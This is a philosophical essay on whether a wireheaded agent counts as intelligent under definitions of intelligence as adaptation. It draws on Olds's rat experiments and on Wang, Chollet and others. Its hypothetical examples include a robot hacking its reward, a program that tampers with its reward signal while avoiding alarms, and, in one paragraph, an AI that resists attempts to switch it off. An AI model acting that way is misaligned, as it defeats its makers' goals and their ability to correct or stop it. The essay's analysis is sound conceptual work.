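# Intelligence as the power to adapt to change, and whether a wireheaded agent has it

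## The question and its terms

Wireheading means obtaining reward by manipulating the reward signal, or the inputs that determine it, instead of achieving what the signal is meant to track. The term grew out of brain research in the 1950s, and writers on artificial intelligence now apply it to programs as well as to animals and people. Psychologists, encyclopedias and computer scientists have often defined intelligence as the power to adapt to change. Wireheading poses a problem for this definition because an agent that spends its time giving itself reward seems to adapt to very little.

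The original case is a rat in an apparatus that the psychologist James Olds (1958) described in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. A pair of silver wires, insulated except at the tips, ran through a hole in the skull deep into the brain. When the rat stepped on a pedal, a weak current flowed for at most half a second, and the rat had to let go and press again to get more. Only the rat could turn the current on, and it got no food or anything else for pressing. When the wires were in a suitable place, rats pressed the pedal hundreds or even thousands of times an hour.

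Suppose someone moves the water bottle to the other end of the box, and an ordinary rat finds it while the wired rat stays on its pedal and goes thirsty. One could say that the wire has made the rat less intelligent, because it no longer copes with a change it would have coped with before it was wired. One could also say that the rat is as intelligent as before, because it could still learn where the water is but prefers the pedal. Both answers sound reasonable, which suggests that the people who give them mean slightly different things by "intelligent".

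### Agents, rewards and short cuts

An agent is a system that receives observations from an environment and chooses actions that affect it. The rat is an agent and the box is its environment. A cleaning robot is also an agent. Its environment is a flat, its observations come from a camera, and its actions are movements of its wheels and brush.

A reward signal is the number or stimulus that an agent receives as a sign of how well it is doing. Suppose the robot's makers have written a program that checks the camera picture and adds a point each time a dirty patch of floor turns clean. The robot learns to do more of whatever brings points. Something in the rat's brain also acts as a reward signal, though nobody wrote it. The studies that Olds reviewed suggested that the current excites cells that normally carry the effects of food and sex.

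"Goal" is harder to define. The robot's makers want a clean floor, and the robot may have that goal as well. Its goal may instead be to collect points, or it may have no goal in any serious sense and merely repeat what was rewarded before. Watching it clean on an ordinary day will not show which is true, because all three would produce the same behaviour. They would lead to different behaviour once the robot came across a short cut to the points.

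Suppose the robot discovers that it can tip out its own dustbin, clean up the mess and tip the bin out again. The camera works, the count is accurate and the robot keeps earning points, but the floor never gets cleaner. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure without doing the task as intended. Wireheading is the narrower case in which the agent takes control of the signal. The robot would be wireheading if it wrote a huge number straight into the memory cell that holds its points, or if it showed its camera a film of dirty patches turning clean. Formal models of agents represent this second trick with a device called the delusion box.

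AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on the risks of AI, explains wireheading with an imagined counter in the agent's head that determines how satisfied the agent is. The agent is wireheaded if something reaches in and turns the counter up even though the agent's "goals" remain unachieved. AISafety.info itself puts "goals" in quotation marks, and the example of the robot shows why one might want them.

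An agent can be wireheaded without tampering with its own reward signal. In the rat experiments, the experimenters implanted the wire. In a thought experiment that AISafety.info also mentions, a powerful AI told to make humans happy pumps them full of heroin, so the humans are wireheaded through the AI's ingenuity, not their own. A program that edits its own reward, by contrast, wireheads itself. A wireheaded agent is therefore any agent whose reward signal now comes from such a shortcut, whoever built it.

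### Where the word comes from

The rat experiments began with a misplaced electrode, according to Olds's 1956 account in *Scientific American*, which HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces. Olds was working under the psychologist D. O. Hebb at McGill University and planned to explore a part of the midbrain that controls sleep. In one animal the electrode missed and landed in a different nerve pathway. Whenever this animal walked into a certain corner of a large box, the experimenters gave its brain a mild shock, and it kept going back to the corner. At first they thought it was curious. Then they found that they could steer it to almost any spot by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction, and they concluded that the shock was a reward. Olds and Milner published the work in December 1954 as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*.

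The word "wirehead" came later, from science fiction, and is usually credited to the American writer Larry Niven. In his novella "Death by Ecstasy", first printed in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 as "The Organleggers", a man is found dead in a locked Los Angeles apartment with a transformer plugged into his head. He has apparently starved while current ran into the pleasure centre of his brain.

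That story certainly contains the idea, but it may not contain the word. In *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a discussion on the Straight Dope message board, one reader who had browsed a collected edition found only "current addiction" in the 1969 story, and found "wirehead" in "The Defenseless Dead", which Niven published in 1973. Another contributor remembered the word from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959) but gave no page, so that claim is weak unless someone finds the passage. Niven is still the most likely source, though the year is somewhat uncertain.

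Fiction also helped establish the picture most people now have of a wirehead as someone who starves in bliss. According to AISafety.info, some of the rats also kept pressing until they died of hunger or thirst. Olds's review reports that certain rats continued for as long as "physiological endurance permitted", without explicitly saying that they died.

### The argument

That picture makes a short argument look very strong:

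1. Intelligence is the power to adapt to change.
2. A wireheaded agent adapts poorly to its environment.
3. So a wireheaded agent is not intelligent.

The first premise is best known as a saying widely credited to the physicist Stephen Hawking, "Intelligence is the ability to adapt to change". The credit is hard to confirm. 6abc's *'Life would be tragic if it weren't funny'* (2018), a news item from the day of Hawking's death, lists the sentence first among his memorable quotations but gives no source. The CEO Magazine's *6 of Stephen Hawking’s best quotes on humanity and intelligence* attributes it to *A Briefer History of Time*, Hawking's 2005 popular book with Leonard Mlodinow, but gives no page number. The sentence is missing from two collections meant to trace quotations to their origin: Today in Science History's *Stephen W. Hawking Quotes*, which has 65 entries, and Wikiquote's page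 *Stephen Hawking*, which doesn't list it among the misattributions either.

Hawking's last book, published in 2018, probably contains a sentence nearly identical to the quotation in a late chapter. If so, the thought was his, but the quotation cannot have started there, because jden (2011) had already posted it under Hawking's name on a personal blog, in *Intelligence is the ability to adapt to change*. The exact wording therefore has no confirmed primary source.

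Hawking's documented view of intelligence is slightly different. He wrote in *A Brief History of Time* (1988) that intelligence and scientific discovery gave our ancestors a survival advantage but may no longer do so, since our discoveries may destroy us. The passage reappears almost word for word in the 2005 book. Someone who thinks intelligence might destroy those who have it can still define it as the ability to adapt, but not if adapting simply means surviving.

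A similar saying attributed to Charles Darwin has a better-documented history. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, it began in 1963 as a paraphrase of Darwin by Leon Megginson, a professor of management and marketing. Megginson wrote that the species that survives is the one best able to adapt, not the most intellectual one. People quote both sayings with approval, although the first equates intelligence with adaptability and Megginson's contrasts them.

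Many published definitions of intelligence include the ability to adapt. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy definitions from reference works, psychologists and AI researchers, and well over a dozen use "adapt", "adjust" or a similar word. Alfred Binet, a pioneer of intelligence testing, wrote in 1905 of a faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances. The *World Book Encyclopedia* defines intelligence as "the ability to adapt to the environment", and the AI researcher Pei Wang defines it as adapting "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter drew on the collection to write their own definition, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They regard the ability to learn and adapt as implicit in it, since an agent without that ability would not succeed across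 such a range.

Others in the collection define intelligence differently. Lewis Terman, another early tester, equated it with abstract thinking, and Edwin Boring with whatever intelligence tests measure. Anyone who sides with Terman can reject the argument at premise 1, because a wireheaded agent might still think abstractly. But the adaptive definition is common and plausible enough that it would be a serious problem if it were wrong about wireheads.

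Premise 1 is about a power, but premise 2 is about what an agent does, and a person who never runs may still be able to run. To get from "adapts poorly" to "lacks the power to adapt", the argument needs the further premise that an agent that could adapt would do so. That is a fair assumption for most animals most of the time, because they need food and water and will use whatever wits they have to get them, but it is doubtful for a wireheaded agent. Adapting poorly would also show at most that an agent is less intelligent than it was, or than others of its kind, rather than "not intelligent".

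### Seizing the signal as a feat

Many people have the opposite intuition about the same cases, at least when the agent is a machine. To take over its own reward when its makers had tried to prevent it, a program would have to work out that its reward is a number computed by some process, find where that process runs, get access to it, and change the number without setting off an alarm. Each of these steps is a problem that nobody trained it to solve. If intelligence is the power to adapt, the program would seem to have shown a good deal of it.

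AISafety.info notes that a wireheading AI might be harmless if it stopped doing anything, but that a powerful one might try to prevent anyone from interrupting its wireheading. Such an AI would have to anticipate repairs, secure a supply of electricity, and respond to every new attempt to switch it off. It would be wireheaded and still adapt extremely well to a changing environment, so premise 2 would be false of it.

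But the intuition applies only to agents that seized their own reward signal, and only where that was hard to do. In Olds's box, a rat would press the pedal just by looking out of the only opening, and rats did so about 25 times in their first hour even when the pedal delivered no stimulation. Finding the short cut there took no more than curiosity and a short memory. A badly designed program might likewise stumble on a way to raise its own score by trying things at random. The argument is also about the agent as it is now, and an agent that showed great intelligence in getting to its reward signal may since have lost that intelligence.

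### What the answer depends on

Some of the disagreement is about what adapting means. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s definition, as Legg and Hutter quote it, allows an individual to adapt by changing itself, by changing its environment or by finding a new one. A program that rewrites its own reward has certainly changed itself, but whether it has adapted or avoided adapting depends on how much the definition requires. On a stricter reading, the agent would have to change its behaviour so that it succeeds again each time circumstances change.

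The word "succeeds" raises the question of whose standard counts. The thirsty rat is failing if the standard is survival, but doing as well as it ever has if the standard is its reward signal. Legg and Hutter's collection includes support for either view. Anne Anastasi tied intelligence to the abilities that survival and advancement in a culture require, while Robert Sternberg called it skill in achieving whatever one wants to attain in life, within one's own sociocultural setting. If the rat wants the current, its hours on the pedal would count in its favour under something close to Sternberg's definition. The robot's makers would apply another standard, whether the floor is clean.

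What the wire has damaged is a question of fact, and the answer may differ from one agent to another. The rat might prefer the current to food and water but still be able to learn as well as before. Or a long period of false reward might erode that ability, so that the rat could no longer find the bottle even if it wanted to. The two rats would look alike to an observer on an ordinary day.

If the ability is intact, the remaining question is whether an unused power is still a power. Cyril Burt, a British psychologist, held that anyone measuring a child's intelligence should try to rule out the effects of "zeal, interest, industry, and the like". On that view, a wire that changes only what the rat cares about does not affect its intelligence. Hans Eysenck used "intelligence" for several things, including the biological basis of mental ability, which he called Intelligence A, and the expression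 of that ability in real-life behaviour, which he called Intelligence B. A rat that sits on its pedal beside a bottle it could easily find may have kept all of its Intelligence A while showing almost no Intelligence B.

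## Choosing what "the power to adapt" means

Whether the rat on its pedal still has the power to adapt depends partly on what that power is. Some people who define intelligence this way mean that an agent copes with new situations, while others mean that it learns from them. The difference hardly matters for a wild rat, which has to learn in order to cope, but it matters a good deal for an agent that could learn and doesn't.

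### Adaptation in psychology

The German psychologist William Stern gave one of the earliest versions in a 1912 book on intelligence testing. He described intelligence as a general ability to adjust one's thinking deliberately to new demands. Doing a familiar job well doesn't meet this definition, because it shows only skill or a good memory. A plant that turns towards a window doesn't meet it either, because it adapts to a change in the light without thinking.

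In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published a symposium in which leading psychologists defined intelligence. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, most of them equated it with one or more specific abilities, and some stressed the ability to adapt or learn. Rudolf Pintner defined it as the "ability to adapt oneself adequately to relatively new situations in life", a definition Legg and Hutter include in their collection. The word "adequately" makes success part of the definition. A person who tries hard to adjust to a new country but never manages it would lack the ability, at least with respect to that country.

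S. S. Colvin, another contributor, gave a more lenient definition, on which a person is intelligent insofar as he "has learned, or can learn, to adjust himself to his environment". The phrase "or can learn" includes people who have not adjusted but could. It would also include a wired rat that ignores the water bottle, provided the rat could still learn where the bottle is. Herbert Woodrow left out the environment and called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity".

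The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget divided adaptation into assimilation, in which the mind takes in a new experience using the schemes it already has, and accommodation, in which it changes those schemes because the experience doesn't fit. Suppose the cleaning robot has met only hard floors and now rolls onto a rug. If it treats the rug as one more floor and starts brushing, it has assimilated the rug. If the fringe keeps jamming the brush and the robot comes to treat rugs as a different kind of surface, it has accommodated. Piaget thought that assimilation never occurs in a pure form, since taking in something new always changes the scheme a little. An agent with a delusion box might be an exception, because it could rewrite its observations to fit its existing schemes and so never have to change them.

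Robert Sternberg once described intelligence as skill in achieving whatever one wants in life, but later tied it more closely to biology under the name "adaptive intelligence". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) cites his 2019 view that all intelligent behaviour contributes in some way to biological adaptation. The same individual can count as intelligent under one definition but not the other, because people and animals often want things that do nothing for their survival, as in the extreme case of the rat that wants only the current.

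### Wang's definition

Psychologists could leave much unsaid because they were describing people, but someone building an intelligent machine needs a definition that excludes some machines. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang defines intelligence as "the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment" while its knowledge and resources are insufficient. He first published the definition in 1995 and has built a reasoning program, NARS, around it.

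A system's knowledge is "insufficient" for a problem here if it has no procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and its resources are insufficient if it lacks the time to run such a procedure. A person looking for work in a strange city usually lacks both, unlike a pocket calculator doing long division.

Wang turns this into three restrictions on how an intelligent system has to work:

- It is finite. Its speed and memory stay roughly constant, so it has to ration them.
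- It works in real time. New tasks can turn up at any moment, and an answer loses value the longer it takes.
- It is open to new tasks and information of any content, including information that conflicts with its beliefs and jobs that call for skills it lacks.

The restrictions apply to the system's overall situation, so many of its tasks may still be easy. They are also why it has to adapt. If a system already knew the perfect procedure for everything it would face, and had time to run it, it would gain nothing from learning.

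This means wireheading can remove most of an agent's need to adapt. Suppose the cleaning robot's only remaining goal concerns the number in its memory cell, and it can set that number at any time. Its knowledge and resources are then sufficient for that goal. It would need to adapt again as soon as someone tried to switch it off or its battery ran low.

For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", which he calls instinct in animals and computation in computers. He explains in his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* that an instinctive system always gives the same solution to the same problem, as a conventional program does, and as many simple animals do when the same stimulus sets off the same response. An intelligent system may change its solution as it gains experience.

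The instinctive system may well perform better. According to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, a fixed response uses fewer resources and is more reliable than learning when nothing changes or when changes follow a predictable cycle. When changes follow no pattern, neither kind of system does well. Learning is an advantage only between these extremes, in environments that change but not too fast or too radically. Performance, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of how intelligent a system is unless one knows what sort of environment it was in.

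### Intelligence as a slope

In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) writes S(t) for a system's problem-solving skill at time t and S′(t) for the rate at which that skill is changing. On a graph of skill against time, S′(t) is the slope of the curve. Wang thinks S(t) should be called "skill" or "expertise", and that S′(t) is closer to what people mean by intelligence.

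Suppose two cleaning robots, A and B, are scored by S, the percentage of rooms each leaves clean in flats it has never seen. A was built to score 60 and has done so every week. B started at 20 and has gained ten points a week, so after four weeks it also scores 60. S is now the same for both, but its weekly rate of change, S′, is 0 for A and 10 for B. A test on a single day would not reveal this difference. Landlords then lay deep carpet in all the flats, and both scores drop to 30. If S′ stays the same for each robot, three weeks later A will still score 30, while B will have changed its behaviour enough to score 60 again.

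A person's skill at a given age is a reasonable guide to how fast they learn. Babies start with broadly similar abilities, so an adult who can do more has probably learned faster. As Wang points out, the original IQ relied on this, because it divided a child's mental age by their actual age. A ten-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Computer programs have no common starting point, so one with a very high score may have had it from the first day and be unable to learn.

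Strictly, the old IQ measures the average rate of learning since birth, so a child who learned quickly for nine years and then stopped would keep a high IQ for some time. To find out how wireheading has affected an agent, we need to measure how fast it has learned since it was wireheaded.

Measuring the slope also requires a suitable scale. Robot B cannot keep gaining ten points a week, because it would reach 100% in week eight and its slope would then fall to zero. Wang expects an adaptive system's slope to stay roughly constant, which makes sense only if the scale is open-ended or new kinds of task keep arriving. He contrasts this with ordinary machine learning, where skill rises during training and then levels off.

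Chen raises a related problem with measuring intelligence by learning efficiency. One student learns quickly at first but slows down after mastering 90% of the material, while another starts slowly but is faster from that point on. Which student is more intelligent depends on which part of the learning curve we look at, and most subjects have no definite end at which to compare overall results. The objection also applies to Wang, and it probably means that anyone who reports a slope has to say where on the curve they measured it.

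A more basic problem for wireheading is that Wang defines intelligence as a capacity, but the slope measures only what that capacity has recently produced. The slope is zero for a robot that cannot learn and also for one that has stopped trying, and a wireheaded agent's curve could be flat for either reason.

### Why a failed attempt counts

Wang uses "adaptation" to mean "the attempt, not the consequence". A system can only adjust to what it has already experienced, and the adjustment will help only if the future resembles the past in the ways that matter. *A General Theory of Intelligence* cites the philosopher David Hume, who argued in 1748 that no reasoning can guarantee this resemblance.

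Suppose the robot notices that its flat is empty on weekday mornings and starts cleaning at ten. A week later the tenant begins to work night shifts and sleep until noon, so the new schedule is now worse than the old one. On Wang's view the robot was still adapting when it changed its schedule, because its past experience supported the change. If adapting required success, whether the robot had adapted on Monday would depend on what the tenant did the following Monday.

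Effort alone doesn't count as an "attempt" to adapt, because an adaptive system doesn't change its behaviour at random. *A General Theory of Intelligence* proposes checking whether a system is adaptive by finding out how far it would achieve its goal if the future were consistent with its past experience. A system that acted at random would fail this test however hard it tried.

Wang also remarks that acknowledging a lack of knowledge or resources without trying to fix it is effectively the same as denying it. A wireheaded rat that keeps pressing the lever while it gets thirstier has plenty of evidence that something is wrong. If it does nothing about it, then in Wang's sense it is failing to adapt at all, rather than adapting badly. Whether it has lost the capacity to try is a separate question.

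### Chollet and the price of a skill

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, agrees with Wang that skill is the wrong thing to measure, but proposes a different replacement. He finds two ideas in Legg and Hutter's definition. One is achieving goals, which is skill, and the other is doing so in a wide range of environments, which at least suggests an ability to learn. AI researchers had mostly measured skill. Skill at chess is good evidence of a person's intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used a general ability to learn it. But a chess program may have got its skill directly from its programmers, in which case the skill reflects their intelligence rather than the program's.

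Chollet's complaint is that developers can "buy" skill. If they build enough knowledge into a system, or train it on enough data, they can raise its score on a given task as high as they like without making it any better at learning. He therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system had to work with. Leaving out the weights that his full formula gives to different tasks, the idea is roughly this:

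intelligence ≈ (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (priors + experience)

"Priors" are what the system knows at the start, and "experience" is what it goes through while learning. "Difficulty of generalising" is high when the situations it must handle differ a lot from those it has practised on. The result is an average over all the tasks in the chosen range.

The practical difference from a slope over time is easiest to see with two more robots. Robot C made exactly the same progress as B but practised in ten times as many rooms. Robot D has learned to write points into its own memory and spends nearly all its time doing that, though it still occasionally cleans a room. The figures are invented, and the tests are equally hard for all four robots.

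| Robot | Score at start | Score after four weeks | Rooms practised in | Gain per week | Gain per room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 60 | 400 | 10 | 0.1 |
| D | 20 | 28 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

B and C are equally intelligent if we measure gain per week, and the wireheaded robot D is far behind them. But D is as intelligent as B if we measure gain per room, because it learns as much from each room and only cleans fewer of them. Dividing gain by experience can therefore distinguish a robot that learns badly from one that seldom practises, which a slope over time cannot do. If D stopped cleaning altogether, however, its gain and experience would both be zero, and its gain per room would be undefined. The example also assumes that D's false points don't spoil what it learns from the rooms it does clean. If they did, its gain per room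 would drop too.

Wang notes that his definition and Chollet's overlap. In one place he describes S′(t) as how the score changes with experience, and on that reading the graph's horizontal axis should perhaps show rooms instead of weeks. But he finds the puzzles Chollet designed as a test too dependent on vision.

A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, objects that intelligence is a capacity, whereas acquiring a skill is a process. The objection seems weaker if intelligence is defined as the efficiency of acquiring skills rather than as the process itself. A parked car has a fuel economy, in the sense that it would use a certain amount of petrol per mile if driven, and an idle agent can have a learning efficiency in the same sense. The other speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts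 that the efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence.

### Speed as a measure

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, argue that AI research should aim for adaptability instead of artificial general intelligence. They argue that the term "artificial general intelligence" has no agreed meaning and that human intelligence, its usual model, isn't general. Humans adapt very well to the kinds of task that mattered in their evolution and poorly to many others. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is good at chess compared with other people, but not compared with a computer.

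They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of general intelligence. A system would have it if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They say this resembles Chollet's definition, except that Chollet wants to measure progress against human intelligence and they see no reason to.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main argument for defining intelligence as adaptation is that adaptation can be measured. Their measure is how fast an agent acquires new skills. If intelligence were instead the ability to do tasks, a tester would have to check every task, and the list keeps growing.

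This is an advantage, although probably a smaller one than they suggest. Before timing an agent, one has to decide which tasks to set, how well it must perform before the clock stops, and what it may know beforehand, since an agent with a lot of relevant knowledge built in will pick up a related task quickly. Chollet makes this point about skill that comes from built-in knowledge, and measuring speed alone doesn't address it. The superhuman threshold also can't define intelligence in general, because rats adapt to many things without exceeding humans at them. The idea of timing an agent does carry over to rats and wireheaded programs.

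Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "utility" undefined, mentioning economic value and social agreement as possible meanings but leaving the choice to others. That is reasonable in a proposal about research goals, but it leaves the question of wireheading open. A program that worked out in ten minutes how to seize its own reward signal has learned something very fast, but whether that counts as intelligence depends on who has to find it useful.

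### What researchers endorse

*Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Monett and Lewis, 2018) reports preliminary results from a survey of professionals in several sectors. According to Chen, the respondents judged nine definitions of intelligence, and Wang's received the most agreement, with a modest majority of 56% agreeing or strongly agreeing. This shows agreement with Wang's wording more than with his theory, since respondents could have assumed that adapting means succeeding.

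A later survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), asked which individual criteria are relevant to intelligence. It collected 303 complete responses, mostly from academics, in fields from machine learning to neuroscience. About 83% of respondents chose adaptability, level with reasoning and just behind generalization at 86%. Only 55% chose goal achievement. Respondents who chose adaptability also tended to choose generalization, the strongest correlation between any two criteria (0.45).

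The gap between 83% and 55% is weak evidence that researchers care more about adapting than about succeeding. Højer and colleagues described adaptability to their respondents as making sense of new environments "and/or handling novel tasks", and handling a task sounds a lot like succeeding at it. They had also drawn up their criteria starting from Legg and Hutter's collection, which mentions adaptation often. The survey is good evidence that the adaptive definition is mainstream, but it doesn't establish which version of it is.

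### Four choices

Whether a wireheaded agent has the power to adapt can depend on which meaning of the phrase we choose. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares leading definitions of artificial general intelligence and concludes that they measure different quantities, so the same system can pass under one and fail under another. Learning more about the system wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

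A workable definition of the power to adapt, for judging a wireheaded agent, is an individual agent's capacity to change its behaviour so that it succeeds again after circumstances change. The definitions above disagree on some of the choices made here, and the opposite choice would also be reasonable in each case.

Wang counts the attempt to adapt, while Pintner's word "adequately" suggests that the outcome matters. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) also want success at tasks to play a larger part. Outcomes are easier to observe, but a single failure may be bad luck. The sensible compromise is to measure success over many changes of the kind the agent's experience could have prepared it for. An agent that tries but is sometimes unlucky will then do well overall, while one that never tries will do badly. We would still need to find out whether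 the second agent could have done better.

**Changing oneself or also the world.** Chen reads Wang as allowing an agent to adapt its environment to its own desires, much as the *Britannica* definition does. It would be strange to forbid this, since a robot that wedges open a door that keeps trapping it has dealt with the problem as well as one that learns to wait. But if every change to the world counts as adaptation, so does a change to the memory cell that holds the robot's points, and wireheading becomes a clear example of successful adaptation. The definition therefore needs some limit on which changes count, and where to put it depends on the standard of success.

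**Individual learning or evolution.** A species can adapt over generations even if none of its members learns anything. Wang excludes this from intelligence because evolution produces changes independently of experience and keeps the ones that happen to work. Individual learning is the right choice for the rat, since the wire is in one animal's brain. Trained programs are harder to classify. Training changes a program in response to experience, but its makers may then freeze it, which in one sense ends its learning. A frozen program can still adapt within a task if it keeps track of what has happened so far and acts on it.

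**Speed or range.** One robot might adjust to rearranged furniture within an hour but never learn to cope with stairs, while another takes a week to learn either. Goldfeder and colleagues care about both how quickly an agent learns a task and the range of tasks it can learn, but their metric is speed. Legg and Hutter's definition emphasises range. There is no obvious way to weigh one against the other, so it seems better to report them separately. A wire might well affect only one of them. For instance, a rat might learn anything that leads to the pedal as quickly as ever but be unable to learn anything else.

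## Testing the definition on hard cases

Ordinary creatures such as bacteria and bees are a better first test of the adaptive definition than a wireheaded rat, because most people already have firm opinions about which of them are intelligent. If the definition is wrong about them, there is little reason to trust it about the rat.

### What a good definition has to do

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar problem around 1950, when scholars were using "probability" in several conflicting ways. He developed a method he called explication, which replaces a vague everyday concept with an exact one that scientists can use. Carnap thought one could only ask how satisfactory a replacement is compared with its rivals, because the everyday concept is too vague to settle whether the replacement is correct. Wang applied Carnap's four criteria to intelligence, and Chen has since used them to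 compare six kinds of definition.

The first criterion is similarity, which means the new concept should fit most of the cases in which people used the old one. Chen imagines someone defining intelligence as the time it takes to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but unrelated to what people mean by the word. The new concept can still depart somewhat from ordinary use. "Fish" once covered whales and seals, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes them, because the narrower one was more useful for zoology.

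Exactness requires wording with one clear meaning. For Chen, the wording should also mean the same thing for people and machines. "Memory" fails this test, since we can add memory to a computer but not to a person.

A concept is fruitful, in Carnap's sense, if it helps scientists state general laws. To judge this, Chen checks whether researchers have a practical way to test for the property, and whether subjects that do better in the test usually do better in similar situations outside it. Simplicity matters least, and Carnap used it mainly to choose between concepts that were otherwise about equally good.

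The criteria often conflict, and Wang admits that researchers weigh them differently. Chen rejects any definition that does very badly on any of the four.

A counterexample shows that a definition departs from ordinary usage, without automatically refuting it. Someone could accept that a wireheaded agent is unintelligent, just as we now accept that a whale isn't a fish. But zoologists had good independent reasons for their concept of fish, and we would need such reasons for the adaptive definition before letting it override our intuitions about wireheads.

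### Is adaptation enough?

Many things adapt without seeming intelligent. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) gives the examples of human skin, which adapts to sunlight by tanning, and bird migration, which is a successful adaptation to the seasons but partly instinctive. Chen adds the example of bacteria. *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (Thórisson, 2020) notes that one can even say sand "adapts" to the shape of a bucket.

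Chen argues that coping with many different environments is not enough to make something intelligent. Some viruses can infect several species, and tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, can survive both freezing and high pressure. Small jumping spiders change how they move to suit their prey. People usually credit these creatures with little or no intelligence.

Wang's rule is a better answer. It counts only changes driven by an individual's own experience, and it deals with most of the cases.

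| Case | What changes | Does the individual's experience drive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sand in a bucket | The shape of the heap | No, sand has no experience or goal |
| Virus with several hosts | The lineage, by mutation and selection | No |
| Tardigrade in ice | Nothing it has learned, since its tolerance is inborn | No |
| Bacteria | Mostly the population, though a cell also reacts to what it has just sensed | Barely |
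| Migrating bird | The species' inborn urge and the bird's own knowledge of the route | In part |
| Jumping spider | Its movements, to suit the prey | Only if it learns from failed hunts |
| Suntan | The colour of one person's skin after exposure | Yes |

The bird and the spider pose little problem for the definition. The inborn parts of their behaviour no longer count as intelligence. A bird that finds one of its stopping places dry and uses a different one the next year has learned something, and calling that a little intelligent seems right. The same goes for a spider that changes its approach after losing its prey.

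The suntan is a harder case because it happens to one individual, depends on that individual's past and helps the skin cope with sunlight. The immune system is harder still, because after one infection it can recognise the same virus and respond faster the next time. Wang's definition covers only information-processing systems, which probably excludes skin but doesn't obviously exclude an immune system.

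Chen considers excluding both by counting an adaptation only if it is based on the individual's beliefs and desires. This brings the definition closer to what people mean by intelligence, but Chen rejects it because it makes the definition less exact and harder to test. Wang's restriction is easier to test, because it is much harder to find out whether a bird has beliefs than whether its autumn flight depends on experience. A biologist can test whether the flight depends on experience by rearing the bird away from others of its kind and seeing which way it heads.

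### Evolution, skin and dishwashing

Wang's answer assumes that evolution doesn't learn from experience, and some biologists dispute this. In *Is evolution more intelligent than we thought?* (2015), a news report on work at the University of Southampton, Richard Watson argues that evolution can learn from experience. He combines evolutionary theory, which explains how random variation and selection produce gradual adaptation, with learning theory, which explains how gradual adaptation can produce intelligent behaviour. He concludes that evolution can show some of the same intelligent behaviour as a learning system.

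If Watson is right, Wang's contrast between experience-driven and experience-independent change is too sharp, but the virus is still not a counterexample to his definition, because the lineage would have learned rather than the individual virus. We might have to call the lineage slightly intelligent, which sounds odd, but Wang's definition already allows groups to be intelligent.

*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence as the capacity of an adaptive system with limited resources to acquire and use internal structure that improves prediction, control and robustness. The structure may be spread across a group. The definition also deliberately includes evolution. The structure may be "learned or evolved", so a bird's inborn sense of direction could contribute to its intelligence. This is coherent, but including evolution does not help with the case of the wireheaded rat,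 because a wire in one rat's brain does not affect the evolution of rats.

Thórisson agrees that the definition should exclude evolution, but for a different reason. Evolution produces a lot of variation and keeps whatever works. Thought relies on reasoning, so a thinker can apply logic to models built from experience and dismiss a silly idea without trying it. If a salesman claims that his rollerblades let people skate through walls, we can reject the claim before seeing them.

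Evolution also cannot take on arbitrary goals. Thórisson therefore proposes defining intelligence as "discretionarily constrained adaptation", still with insufficient knowledge and resources. The agent, or someone else, must be able to add conditions unrelated to the nature of the task. For example, a person washing dishes can also try not to break any, or to finish before noon. Tanning is an adaptation that does not meet this requirement, because nobody can make skin tan only on weekdays.

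A rat can't follow instructions about dishes, but it can meet a version of this requirement. An experimenter can decide that a lever will release food only after a tone, or only in the left half of the box, and the rat will usually learn the rule. The immune system does less well because, although it copes with an enormous variety of foreign substances, it can't take on any other kind of problem. Thórisson's condition excludes the immune system most clearly if we read it as a condition on the range of problems a system can take on.

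Range also matters in human learning. Gignac and Szodorai describe two college students who practised repeating strings of digits. A typical adult can repeat about seven, but the students reached 68 and 82 after roughly 250 hours of practice, and one of them reached 106 after another 350 hours. In a separate study, however, training people on digits did not improve their memory for letters. Gignac and Szodorai call this kind of achievement expertise and reserve "intelligence" for success at goals that are new to the agent.

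The digit students are a problem for the view that a single improvement through experience proves intelligence. They are less of a problem for a definition based on how well an agent copes with many different changes, because we learn very little about that from six hundred hours spent on one trick. So adaptation alone is not enough to define intelligence, but an individual's capacity to adapt through experience, over a range of new tasks and conditions, comes fairly close.

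### Is adaptation necessary?

Crosby and Shevlin worry that Wang's definition leaves out some intelligent agents. One type is the "Resilient Expert", which knows so much, and has so many backup methods, that it hardly ever lacks the knowledge or resources to solve a problem. Their example is a bee, which navigates by landmarks and the position of the sun, and can fall back on the polarisation of light on overcast days. It also keeps track of the speed and direction of its flight.

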